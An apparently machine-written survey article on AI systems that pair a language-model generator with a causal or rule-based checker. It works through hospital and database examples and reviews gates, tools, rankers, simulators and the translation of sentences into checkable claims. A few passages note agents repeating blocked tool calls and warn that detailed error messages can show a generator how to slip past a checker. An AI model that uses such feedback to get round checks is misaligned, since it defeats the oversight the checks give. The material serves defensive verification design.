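# Composite AI systems that pair causal models with generative models: architecture, verification, and escalation when uncertain

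## Causal models, generative models and why they are combined

Some AI systems pair a generative model, which proposes an answer or an action, with a separate causal model that checks the proposal before anyone relies on it. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) gives an example in which a language-model agent that manages a database proposes adding an index (a lookup structure meant to make queries faster) to a table. Before the call runs, the CIVeX program checks it using a diagram of what influences what in that database. Query volume and write volume both affect whether a table gets an index and how fast the table responds. The logs record both volumes, so CIVeX can correct for them. It estimates that the index saves 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower confidence bound of 2.85, and allows the call.

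Rovai then alters the diagram only by adding an unrecorded factor that affects both the indexing and the response time. The logs are no longer enough to separate the index's effect from the hidden factor's, so CIVeX withholds execution. If the change needs few resources and is reversible, CIVeX calls for a trial; otherwise it abstains. The agent's proposal is the same in both versions. Rovai made up the case as an illustration.

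The agent in this example is the *generator*, the generative model (usually a large language model) that proposes an answer, a plan or an action. CIVeX is the *checker*, which accepts, rejects or declines to judge each proposal. When the checker declines to judge, the system can *abstain*, returning no answer because it cannot support one, or *escalate* the case to a person or a more capable model.

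### The term "composite AI"

Companies that sell such systems often call them "composite AI", a term that originally had a much wider meaning. It comes from Gartner, a market-research firm whose yearly "Hype Cycle" charts track excitement about new technologies. Goasduff (2020), in *2 Megatrends Dominate the Gartner Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2020*, lists composite AI and generative AI among five newcomers to that year's AI chart. A press release from Exponential AI (2020), a vendor that Gartner had picked as an example, gives the original definition as "the combined application of different AI techniques" to learn more efficiently and solve more kinds of business problem. That definition does not include causal models. BigDATAwire's *Composite AI* (2021) named rule-based systems, language processing, optimization and graph methods among the techniques, and quoted a product director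 at the software company SAS who had been calling the same idea "multi-disciplinary analytics".

Causal AI had its own entry on Gartner's chart by 2023. The glossary in *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2023 Gartner Hype Cycle* (Perri, 2023) lists causal AI separately from composite AI, but classifies neurosymbolic AI, which joins machine learning to explicit symbols and rules, as a form of composite AI.

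Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, did much to establish the narrower usage. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that in July 2023 the company combined causal, predictive and generative AI in one product and called the combination "hypermodal". Its executive Bernd Greifeneder justified the combination by saying that "only causal AI can deterministically know the root cause of an issue". Dynatrace's *What is composite AI?*, last updated in March 2026, uses the same three types of AI as its example of composite AI and claims that combining them brings precision and context to generated output. Dynatrace is describing its own product, and it gives no measurements to support the claim. Researchers mostly use other names, such as "causal world model" or "neuro-symbolic-causal architecture", for systems that would fit the vendors' description.

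### What each model contains

A generative model learns which outputs are likely. Training adjusts a large language model until it gives high probability to the words that come next in its training text. Later rounds shift the probability toward answers that people or automatic tests rate well. To answer a question, the model picks a next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

How much such a model learns about causes is disputed. Darko Matovski, chief executive of the causal-AI vendor causaLens, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Causal AI* in 2024 that the probabilistic language of these models "has no notion of cause and effect". Belle, of the University of Edinburgh, takes much the same view in *Beyond Large Language Models*, arguing that the models exploit statistical correlations and do not reason about consequences. That claim is too strong without qualification. Rovai gave Claude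 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, the causal diagram and a statistical summary of the logs, and asked it to perform the same task as CIVeX. Where hidden influences were mild, it scored 2.28 on the benchmark's utility scale, against 2.29 for CIVeX. Where the hidden influence was strong enough to reverse the apparent effect, it scored 1.65 against 2.23, largely because it rejected too many good actions.

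A more defensible complaint is that a generative model's fluent answer may rest on sound or poor causal assumptions, and the reader has no list of them to check.

A causal model is such a list. Its first part is a *causal graph*, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. A *structural causal model* adds a rule for how each variable arises from its causes and from chance. In the formal definition, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and restated in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, the model has four parts: the variables V that it explains, the outside influences U that it does not explain, a function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form

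v = f(pa, u)

where *pa* stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and *u* for the outside influence on it.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a drug works. The example needs only three variables: how severe a patient's illness is, whether the patient gets the drug, and whether the patient recovers. Doctors give the drug mainly to severely ill patients, so an arrow runs from severity to drug. Severely ill patients recover less often whether or not they get the drug, so another arrow runs from severity to recovery. A third arrow, from drug to recovery, represents the effect the hospital wants to know about. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither affects the other.

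With this model in hand, one can put three different questions, which Pearl arranges as a ladder.

The lowest rung is association, written P(y | x), which is how often patients recover among those who happened to get the drug. The next rung is *intervention*, written P(y | do(x)), which is how often patients would recover if the hospital gave the drug to everyone. The *do-operator*, do(X), means setting X to a value from outside rather than observing that X has that value. In the graph, an intervention on the drug erases the arrow from severity to drug, because severity no longer affects who gets it, and leaves the other arrows in place. The top rung is *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened in one actual case under a different action, such as whether a patient who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with the drug.

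### The hospital example in numbers

Suppose the hospital has records for 1,000 patients, half with mild cases and half with severe ones. Doctors gave the drug to 20% of the patients with mild cases and 80% of those with severe cases.

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
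| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All treated | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| All untreated | 500 | 360 | 72% |

The drug raises recovery by 10 points among both mild and severe patients, but it looks harmful in the last two rows, where recovery is 14 points lower with it. This is because four in five treated patients were severe cases, compared with one in five untreated patients. Severe patients recover at a rate 40 points lower, so this 60-point difference in the share of severe cases lowers the drug's apparent effect by 24 points (0.6 × 40). Subtracting 24 from the real benefit of 10 points gives the 14-point deficit.

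The remedy is to weight the mild and severe rates by how common each kind of patient is in the hospital as a whole, and to ignore how common each is among the treated. This is *back-door adjustment*:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is recovery and z is the severity level. If everyone gets the drug, recovery is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. If no one does, it is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The drug therefore raises recovery by 10 percentage points. The ordinary conditional rate P(y | x) uses the same sum but replaces P(z) with P(z | x), the severity mix among patients who got that treatment, and this substitution causes the entire 24-point error.

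Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real records. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, retell a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each group. Open surgery succeeded more often than a keyhole procedure on small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and on large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), but less often overall (78.0% against 82.6%). Surgeons had used open surgery for most of the large stones, which are harder to treat. Small stones made up 51% of all cases. Weighting each treatment's success rates by the overall shares of small and large stones, as in the hospital example, gives about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the keyhole procedure. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same reweighting and also finds open surgery ahead.

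### What the graph adds to the data

Adjusting for severity takes only simple arithmetic, but deciding whether to adjust takes knowledge from outside the table. A second example from Bonovas and Piovani shows how difficult that decision can be. In eight Dutch hospitals, patients who received preventive antibiotics had fewer urinary infections overall than patients who did not, 3.3% against 4.6%. When the hospitals are split by infection rate, the result reverses. Patients who received antibiotics had more infections in both the low-rate hospitals (1.8% against 0.7%) and the high-rate hospitals (13.3% against 6.5%). Bonovas and Piovani treat the hospital group as a confounder and trust the split figures. But infection is the outcome under study, so if antibiotics change infections, they also affect which group a hospital falls into. The case for adjusting is therefore weaker than in the kidney-stone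 example, even though the two tables show the same pattern.

A causal graph makes this a question with a definite answer. A *back-door path* is a route between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X, such as drug ← severity → recovery. Such paths can make X and Y associated even when X has no effect on Y. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* describes the back-door criterion, which allows adjustment for a set of variables Z if Z blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X influences. Severity meets both conditions. A group that depends on the hospital's infection rate fails the second if antibiotics affect infections at all.

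A causal quantity is *identifiable* when it can be computed from the available data and the assumed causal graph. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives one simple sufficient condition, which is that the data include every direct cause of X. The hospital's records meet it because they include severity, the only direct cause of receiving the drug. Estimating the effect also requires both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If doctors had given the drug to every severe patient, the records would not show how severe patients fare without it. Pearl's do-calculus gives general rules for finding other ways to identify an effect. If the hospital had never recorded severity, the effect would not be identifiable from these records, which could at most give a range for it.

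Adjusting for too much can do as much damage as adjusting for too little, and language models do make this mistake. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a team of language-model agents that test hypotheses about medical images. In one run, the agents examined whether a mutation in a gene called IDH in brain tumours is associated with how much of the tumour lights up on a scan. The raw relationship was among the strongest in the dataset (r = 0.71). The agents decided that tumour grade, a measure of malignancy, might be a confounder and adjusted for it, and the relationship disappeared. Grade is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause works, because it lies on the causal pathway from the mutation to the scan. Holding it fixed removes the effect under study. *VERITAS* attributes the failure to a general habit of adjusting for potential confounders without considering each variable's role, and proposes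 that agents draw a causal graph before choosing what to adjust for. The paper does not test this proposal, which would help only if the agents correctly drew the arrow from mutation to grade.

More data does not solve the problem. If the hospital collected a million more records without severity in them, it would estimate the 58% and 72% figures more precisely and still conclude that the drug does harm. Song and Cai (2026) prove a general version of this for software agents in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*. When a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, even the best possible predictor learned from passive observation keeps a fixed error once the agent starts to act. For example, an agent that has often seen a payment update followed by a shipment can learn that sequence perfectly and still predict the wrong result when it updates the payment itself.

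This argument has a limit, which affects how much a causal checker can add. Madapathi (2026) points out in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that if the predictor sees the full state of the system, and nothing unobserved drives both action and outcome, then P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are equal once one conditions on that state. An ordinary statistical model given the severity column would learn the rates 90, 80, 50 and 40 and give the right result for each kind of patient without a causal graph. The graph would still supply the reason for including severity. Madapathi also expects a structural model to help when data are scarce or an agent combines actions in ways it has never tried, because each rule in the model can be learned separately and then reused.

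Counterfactual questions require a more detailed model than interventional ones. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* notes that a causal graph does not directly represent counterfactual outcomes. Answering a question about one patient also requires the rules that determine the patient's outcome. Suppose a mild patient went untreated and did not recover, and each patient has a hidden frailty score, spread evenly from 0 to 100. A mild patient recovers without the drug if the score is below 80 and with the drug if it is below 90. This patient's score is therefore at least 80, and the chance that the drug would have helped is one half. If recovery with the drug and recovery without it instead depend on two independent chance events, the chance is 90%. Both sets of rules reproduce every figure in the hospital's table, and both would give the same results in a randomized trial. A checker that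 judges "what would have happened" therefore relies on assumptions that even a perfect experiment could not confirm. For the more common question of whether to take an action, the interventional figures are usually enough.

### The case for pairing

The hospital's causal model has three variables. It cannot interpret a doctor's question or clinical notes, and it cannot suggest a treatment that isn't in its graph. A language model can do all of this, but if it is given the hospital's summary table, it may well produce a persuasive paragraph recommending that doctors stop using the drug. A doctor can disagree with the paragraph's conclusion, but with the graph, a doctor can point out that age is missing or that an arrow points the wrong way, and someone can fix it and run the numbers again. The two are combined so that the language model can handle open-ended language and people can inspect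 the assumptions in the causal model.

A vendor's article for the World Economic Forum, by Matovski, likens generative AI to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive thinking and causal AI to his slow, deliberate kind. The analogy is not evidence that the combination works. In the article's hypothetical example, a retail executive types a question about a price change into a language model, which then runs causal models of pricing and supply to answer it.

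Belle cites a better precedent in AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, two Google DeepMind systems that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems by using a neural network to search for promising steps and a symbolic engine to enforce logical validity. Belle adds that competition mathematics has fixed rules and checkable solutions, and that less formal problems are harder. The difficulty for causal checkers is that they work from a graph that somebody drew or a program estimated, whereas a proof checker works from axioms its users have agreed on. Rovai's guarantee for CIVeX holds only if the graph is correct.

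There is direct evidence on combining the two kinds of model, but an early example needs careful reading. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Akarlar (2025) had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o set prices in a simulated online shop for 52 weeks. Instructed to pursue sales volume, the agent discounted so heavily that it lost about $99,000. With a rule checker that blocked prices below a minimum margin, it made a profit of $658,000. When it could also consult a causal forecast of profit and customer trust, it dropped the deep discounts and made $1.52 million. This is not a clean comparison, because the prompt for the full system set a balanced goal of profit and trust and mentioned the volume-first policy as context, while the agent on its own received only the volume goal. In a separate test, all three versions had the same balanced instruction, and adding the forecast to the rules raised profit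 by much less, from $1.69 million to $1.89 million. Each figure comes from one simulated year.

The pairing is worthwhile only if the proposals that pass the check are wrong less often than the generator's unchecked output, by enough to make up for the good proposals that the checker blocks and the labour of building the graph. A checker would fail that test if it accepted wrong proposals almost as readily as correct ones, or if it left out the same factors as the generator. For example, if the hospital's language model had only the summary table and the hospital's causal graph omitted severity, both would put the drug 14 points behind, and the doctors would mistake the agreement for confirmation.

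## How the two models are connected

A causal model can stop a wrong proposal only if it receives the proposal and its output affects what happens next. Published systems connect the generator and the causal model in four main ways. The table applies each to the hospital example, where a language model has seen the summary figures and is about to give advice on the drug.

| Arrangement | What goes into the causal model | What comes out | What settles the matter |
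|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | One finished proposal: "stop giving the drug" | Accept, reject or no verdict | The checker's verdict |
| Tool | Any question the generator sends, if it sends one | An estimate, such as "+10 points" | The generator's own judgement |
| Ranker | Several proposals: stop the drug, give it to everyone, give it to severe cases only | A score for each | A formula that compares the scores |
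| Simulator | The present situation and each possible action | The predicted situation over the next few steps | A planning program with a safety rule |

A system can combine these connections. Akarlar's pricing agent could use a causal forecast as a tool, and its prices had to pass a rule checker that worked as a gate.

### A compulsory gate

With a gate, the software that runs the agent intercepts each proposal, and nothing takes effect until the checker accepts it. CIVeX works this way. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how to build a gate, though its system uses rules and has no causal model. The system checks customer-service agents' tool calls (requests to other software, such as to issue a refund) against service policies written in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs.

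When an agent proposes a call, LeanGuard copies the relevant facts from the company's database, adds the record of earlier calls and checks the proposed call against the policy. It allows the call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no rule produces an error. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the policy. The guarantee holds only if the database facts are accurate and every call that matters goes through LeanGuard.

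LeanGuard was tested on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with five Qwen models. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 calls that both broke the Lean policy and changed the database, but with it they made none.

A causal checker could use the same mechanism, with estimated effects in place of LeanGuard's rules. The guarantee would be weaker because it would depend on the causal graph as well as the database.

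Rules in the generator's prompt can improve its answers, but they do not act as a gate. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) translated accounting and regulatory rules into a formal language and gave them to a financial question-answering agent as guidance. The agent answered 94.7% of questions correctly, and the rules accounted for 4.3 points of that. However, no program compares the finished answer with the rules, so an answer that breaks one still reaches the user.

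### A tool the generator may call

In *CausalAgent* (2026), a language-model agent chooses an algorithm to learn a causal graph from data. It sends the data to that algorithm on a tool server and gets back a list of variables and a table of the arrows between them. Another agent turns these into a report, and the user can then ask follow-up questions.

This arrangement suits exploratory work, where the user does not yet know which variables matter and has no finished proposal to test. It is weaker as a safeguard, because the causal model runs only when the generator calls it. A language model that had confidently concluded from the hospital's summary figures that the drug is harmful might never call the causal model.

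### A ranker of several candidates

A ranker compares proposals with one another, and something always comes out on top. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPlan*, built one for Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup together. A language model suggests several next actions, each with a probability *p*ₐ. A causal model gives each action a score *p*꜀ that depends on the state of the kitchen and the previous action. The program combines them as

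*p* = γ*p*ₐ + (1 − γ)*p*꜀

where γ sets how much weight the language model gets. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one and draws the next action at random in those proportions. If the language model suggests only actions that do not exist in the game, the program takes the action with the highest causal score.

In one of the game's kitchens, an agent built on the small model Llama-8B averaged 121 points without the causal scores, 141 with them, and 151 with the fallback added. Each delivered soup earns 20 points, so the full system delivered about one and a half more soups per game than the agent without causal scores.

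The word "causal" can be misleading here, because Nguyen and colleagues trained the scoring model to predict the next action from recordings of other players. A high score means that earlier players tended to take that action in that situation. This is enough to weed out senseless moves, such as putting an onion in the pot before picking one up. A hospital ranker built the same way would learn that doctors give the drug to severely ill patients, but not whether the drug helps them.

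A ranker is only useful if it contains knowledge that the generator lacks. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. For 1,590 decisions with four possible actions each, they used a planning program to find the best action and had a language model rate each action after reading a note about what would happen next. When the notes described the true outcome, the three models they tested chose correctly 8 to 11 percentage points more often than with no notes. When each model wrote its own notes, its accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. Notes written by a larger model, Qwen-27B, raised the accuracy of Llama-8B by 5 points.

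Self-written notes did help over whole games, raising Qwen-27B's completion rate from 81.3% to 90.3%. But notes that only repeated what the agent had already seen at each location produced two thirds of that gain, which suggests that the simulations worked mostly as reminders. This is a reason for caution about having a language model write both the proposals and the causal graph that ranks them.

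### A simulator used during planning

A simulator predicts the situation an action leads to, so a planner can look for side effects that appear some steps later. Madapathi's example is a database change that runs correctly and matches the request but silently removes a constraint that other services depend on. In the planner Madapathi tested, a causal model predicts the next three steps for each candidate action. The planner discards every action whose predicted path breaks a safety rule, then picks the remaining action that scores best on the goal. If none remain, it defers.

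The tests used artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables and no language models. Madapathi scored safety violations on a scale where 0 is the result of a planner that knows the true equations and 1 that of a planner that assumes actions change nothing. With 20 variables, the causal model scored 0.41 and the best conventional predictor 0.53. With 10 variables, the scores were 0.25 and 0.31, a difference within the noise. The causal model's advantage was clearer when actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training (0.18 against 0.28 with 10 variables).

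These results depend on which variables the causal model uses, a design choice that matters for every arrangement. The causal model did well when its variables were those that the actions set and the safety rule referred to. When it had to learn its own internal variables, it scored 0.68 with 10 variables, worse than any of the conventional predictors, because changing an internal variable no longer matched the intended change in the system. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement after finding that the model behind it had learned a graph with no arrows.

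In Song and Cai's Causal Compose system, the language model proposes one action at a time and revises it if the predicted effects conflict.

Researchers often call such a simulator a *world model*, a program that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that give their predictions as text and sorts them by how they represent the state. Free text is easy for language models to read and write but does little to keep predictions consistent. Structured records name the entities and relations, which makes changes easier to track. Executable code constrains predictions the most, where the domain's rules are precise enough to write down.

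### What agents did with an optional simulator

The choice between a gate and a tool matters mainly because agents can use tools badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested how well nine models that handle both text and images used a simulator. The simulator was an exact copy of the task environment, so its predictions could not be wrong, and an agent could try actions in it without consequences. The four kinds of task were crossing a grid without falling into a hole, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

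Each model was tested under three conditions: without being told about the simulator, with the option to use it, and with instructions to simulate actions before taking them. The table gives the results for the first two conditions, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Share of cases in which it simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
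| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

With the simulator available, six models did worse by 4 to 8 points, two improved by one or two points, and one did not change. Using the simulator more often did not help, since Llama-4-Maverick used it almost every time and lost the most. Performance fell further when the instructions required simulation.

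Qian and colleagues sorted the failures with the help of GPT-4o. Many agents kept simulating and replanning without acting, and others misread the simulation results. Success was also lower in cases with more simulator calls, though the difficulty of those cases may well explain both. In a further test on questions about images, access to a video generator as the simulator changed average accuracy by no more than a point, and GPT-5 never called the generator.

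The one large gain was on the grid task, where GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89%. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and only the two newest OpenAI models improved overall, so current models may use such a tool better.

The study is good evidence against relying on an optional tool as a safeguard. An agent with a tool has to decide when to call it, what to ask and how to interpret the answer, and these agents made mistakes in all three decisions even though the answers were accurate. Requiring the agent to consult the simulator removes only the decision about when to call it. A gate removes all three, because a separate program runs the check and acts on the result. Qian and colleagues did not test a gate, so their results do not show that one would have made the agents more successful. A gate that checked the agents' moves could have blocked bad ones, but it would not have helped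 the agents find better ones.

### After a failed check

The simplest response to a failed check is to block the proposal and tell the generator only that it did not go through. In the LeanGuard tests, this lowered the share of tasks completed from 72.7% to 68.9%, and some agents repeated the blocked call.

Another response is to show the generator its errors and let it retry. Sankar and colleagues did this by returning the rule that the call had broken and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Agents corrected 48 actions, up from 34, and task completion recovered to 70.9%. Four of the five models did better with this feedback than with a bare refusal. The largest model fell from 75.9% to 71.2%, but each task ran only once per condition, so some of these differences are chance.

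Retrying carries a risk when the checker makes errors. Suppose it accepts one wrong proposal in ten, and the generator sends three different wrong proposals in a row. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Detailed error messages could make this worse by showing the generator what to change to pass. LeanGuard avoids the problem for the rules in its policy, because it denies a forbidden call every time. However, its policy does not cover everything in the companies' written instructions. A language model acting as judge still found violations of those instructions in 5.6% of conversations with bare refusals and 6.5% with feedback, compared with 9.7% with no gate. These figures are approximate because the judge was one of the models under test.

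A program can also repair the proposal. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, LeanGuard's repair search can change the 70 to 40 and prove that the policy allows it. In a test on recorded refusals, the search found a repair for 88 of the 252 caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in two milliseconds. It is not yet part of the running system. Someone must also define which changes preserve the user's intention, and this may be the hard part for causal advice. If the check rejects "stop giving the drug", the nearest acceptable proposal could be to continue current practice or to give the drug to everyone, and the graph alone cannot determine which of these the doctor would consider close.

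The remaining response is to escalate, but systems often retry first because escalation uses more resources. Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* describes IBM's SOFAI, in which a fast solver, such as a language model, answers first and a separate module judges the answer. The fast solver can revise its answer based on feedback. If that fails, the problem goes to a slower solver that reasons with explicit rules. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who leads the work, says one or two rounds of revision are often enough, but the article gives no figures.

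A checker must also handle cases where it cannot run properly because a record is missing or a program has crashed. A system that *fails closed* refuses the proposal in these cases, and one that *fails open* lets it through. A system can fail open by accident. Suppose the hospital has a rule that the drug is allowed if the patient is not allergic to it, and one patient has no allergy record. A carelessly written program finds no allergy, concludes that "allergic" is false and allows the drug. LeanGuard distinguishes "false" from "could not evaluate", and it refuses a call if any relevant rule could not be evaluated.

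Refusing by default reduces the number of tasks a system completes, and the size of the reduction depends on what the system is allowed to do. Sankar and colleagues also ran LeanGuard in a setting where agents were allowed to read records but not change anything. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because many of the tasks required a change.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps an expert write damage reports on medical devices. It does not generate text if a mandatory detail is missing from the input, but for smaller omissions it shows a warning and continues.

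### From a sentence to a structured claim

In all four arrangements, a program must turn the generator's sentences into *structured claims* before any causal calculation, because the causal model works with variables. A structured claim is a record with named variables, values and relations that another program can test.

*Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a format for causal questions that also works for statements. A language model extracts the variable that someone changes, the outcome as worded in the sentence, a standard name for that outcome, the direction of the effect, and whether the sentence contains a negation. Because the format keeps the standard name separate from the original wording, "fewer patients get better" and "recovery falls" can lead to the same calculation.

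In "the drug lowers recovery", the changed variable is the drug, the outcome is recovery, the direction is down and there is no negation. The program must then match these words to the variables in the hospital's graph. Lan and colleagues compare words and variables in three respects. The *entity* has to be the same, so a different drug does not match. The *quantity* has to be the same, so "recovery among patients over 60" matches only part of the graph's recovery variable. The *state* has to be compatible, so "failure to recover" conflicts with "recovery" even though the words are nearly the same. In their system a language model also makes these comparisons, so the check can be wrong if the model misinterprets the words or variables.

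The match gives the program its variables, but the calculation also needs several things that the sentence leaves out. A careful record shows where each part came from.

| Part of the claim | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Drug, given or not given | The sentence, matched to the graph |
| Outcome | Recovery, yes or no | The sentence, matched to the graph |
| Direction | Down | The word "lowers" |
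| Patients | All 1,000 in the records | The translator's assumption |
| Comparison | Everyone gets the drug against no one gets it | The translator's assumption |
| Type of quantity | Effect of an intervention | The translator's reading of "lowers" |

The verdict depends on the last row. If the translator treats the sentence as a claim about an intervention, the program adjusts for severity, finds that recovery would be 70% with the drug and 60% without it, and rejects the sentence. If the translator takes it to mean that treated patients recover less often, the program compares their 58% recovery rate with 72% for untreated patients and accepts the sentence. The data, the graph, and the quality of the arithmetic are the same in both cases. A doctor who hears that the claim "passed the causal check" will assume that the program tested the effect of the drug.

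The origin of a fact also matters because the generator may have made it up. LeanGuard takes facts such as who owns an order from the company's database and does not count the agent's text as evidence. If the agent writes that the customer has agreed to a charge, this has no effect. The customer has to confirm through a separate channel, and the confirmation applies to one exact proposal and works only once. Similarly, the hospital system would take each patient's severity from the medical record and ignore any severity that the language model mentions in its argument.

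### Replaying business rules

*Agentic AI reliability*, a page by the software company causaLens, describes a product built around structured claims. The page calls it "a preview of what we are building" and gives no measurements. The product is intended for decisions that follow written policy, such as whether to approve a transaction. The agent must submit the facts it found, the rule they trigger and the resulting decision. Ordinary code, without a language model, then applies the policy's rules to those facts. If the result differs from the agent's decision, the code blocks the decision and returns the exact errors so the agent can try again. Language models judge softer qualities, such as whether the research was thorough, only after the decision passes this check.

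The agent must also state what would have changed the outcome, and the code tests each statement by running the rules again with the altered fact. The code rejects statements that use impossible values, such as a risk level of "banana". When the company's own systems can work out a fact, such as whether a name is on a sanctions list, they write it into the record and the agent cannot alter it.

causaLens calls this "causal verification", but it differs from estimating a causal effect. Suppose the hospital has a written rule that severely ill patients without an allergy get the drug. An agent recommends the drug for one patient and adds that it would not have done so if the illness had been mild. The code reruns the rule with "mild" and confirms this. The confirmed statement is a genuine counterfactual about how the hospital decides, and it would be just as true if the drug were useless. The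 hospital wrote the rule, so it knows exactly how the facts produce the decision, and no confounder can interfere. It did not write the process by which patients recover. To learn about that process it needs data and a causal graph, and either may mislead it.

causaLens concedes a further limit. A pass shows that the decision fits the facts in the record, but any facts that the agent collected may still be false. Only the facts that the company's systems supply escape this problem, and then only as far as those systems are right. For decisions that really do consist of applying a policy, this is still a worthwhile check, because it catches an agent whose conclusion contradicts its own findings.

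### Checking text that has no fixed form

Much of what a generator writes does not fit into a table of facts and rules, so HAIMEDA uses exact comparison where it can and approximate comparison elsewhere. After the language model writes a section of a damage report, a program extracts the dates, numbers and identifiers and compares them with the source documents. It treats 03.11.2024 and 2024-11-03 as the same date, and flags an identifier that does not match. For whole statements, it combines five measures of similarity, based on shared words and on numerical representations of meaning, and flags any statement with no close counterpart in the sources. The expert reviews all flagged items.

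Sigloch and Benzmüller added false details to reports or removed true ones, then ran 100 tests of each part. The program caught 83% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers, and 72% of invented statements. It detected 90% of missing dates, numbers and identifiers, but only 65% of missing statements. Exact comparison probably fell short of 100% because the program first has to find the details with text patterns, which cannot cover every way of writing them. Checking statements was also slow, at about 17 seconds per chapter.

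These checks test whether the text agrees with its sources, but similarity doesn't reliably show whether a causal claim is right. "The drug lowers recovery" and "the drug raises recovery" differ by one word and would probably get a high similarity score. A causal checker therefore has to translate the most important sentences into variables and directions of effect.

### Errors in translation

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) measured how well the language model GPT-5.3 fills in such a record, using 174 causal questions, each with a real dataset and a description of its columns. The model had to name the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for, the research design and the type of effect, along with details specific to the design.

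| Part of the specification | Correct |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 96.0% |
| Details specific to the design | 90.8% |
| Treatment | 87.4% |
| Research design | 81.0% |
| Type of effect | 74.7% |
| Variables to adjust for | 70.7% |
| Everything | 37.9% |

The last figure is low mainly because the model had to get six parts right. If errors in the six parts were independent, it would get them all right about 33% of the time. The test was also harder than translating a sentence, since the model had to choose a research design. Some errors were minor, such as the 28 cases in which the model chose the right design but gave the effect the wrong technical name. Its numerical estimates were better than its specifications, with 83.3% inside the reference answer's margin of error.

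Errors in choosing variables are more worrying for a checker. In 42 cases the model left out a variable it needed to adjust for, the mistake that turns the hospital's 10-point benefit into a 14-point harm. In 24 cases, all based on one textbook study of home visits to infants, it mistook observational data for data from a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question misled it.

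Extracting a whole chain of causes from a piece of reasoning is also error-prone. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports an audit of 50 such extractions, of which 28 had no faults. In 14, the program missed a causal link that the text only implied, and in 6 it added a link that was not in the text. By contrast, *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) describes the translation step as stable, but its benchmark comes with a fixed list that assigns a symbol to each description. A hospital could draw up a similar list for its own graph to help with variable names, but the list would not settle what "lowers" means.

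A checker cannot detect a bad translation because it receives only the translation. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. A theorem says that a continuous function on a compact set (for example, a closed interval) attains its maximum, so there is one point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. A faulty translation into Lean swaps the order and states that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true because each point can serve as its own answer. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, and a proof of it would be valid, but it would not prove the theorem.

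Formal specifications for software can also misstate the requirements they are meant to express. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified programs, found 21 specifications that misstated the problem, 10 that were too strict or too loose, and 4 that left out special cases. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and Henniger (2026) point out that a proof of something narrower than the author asked for passes every check but is worthless. They assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal versions to test programs that try to detect such mismatches.

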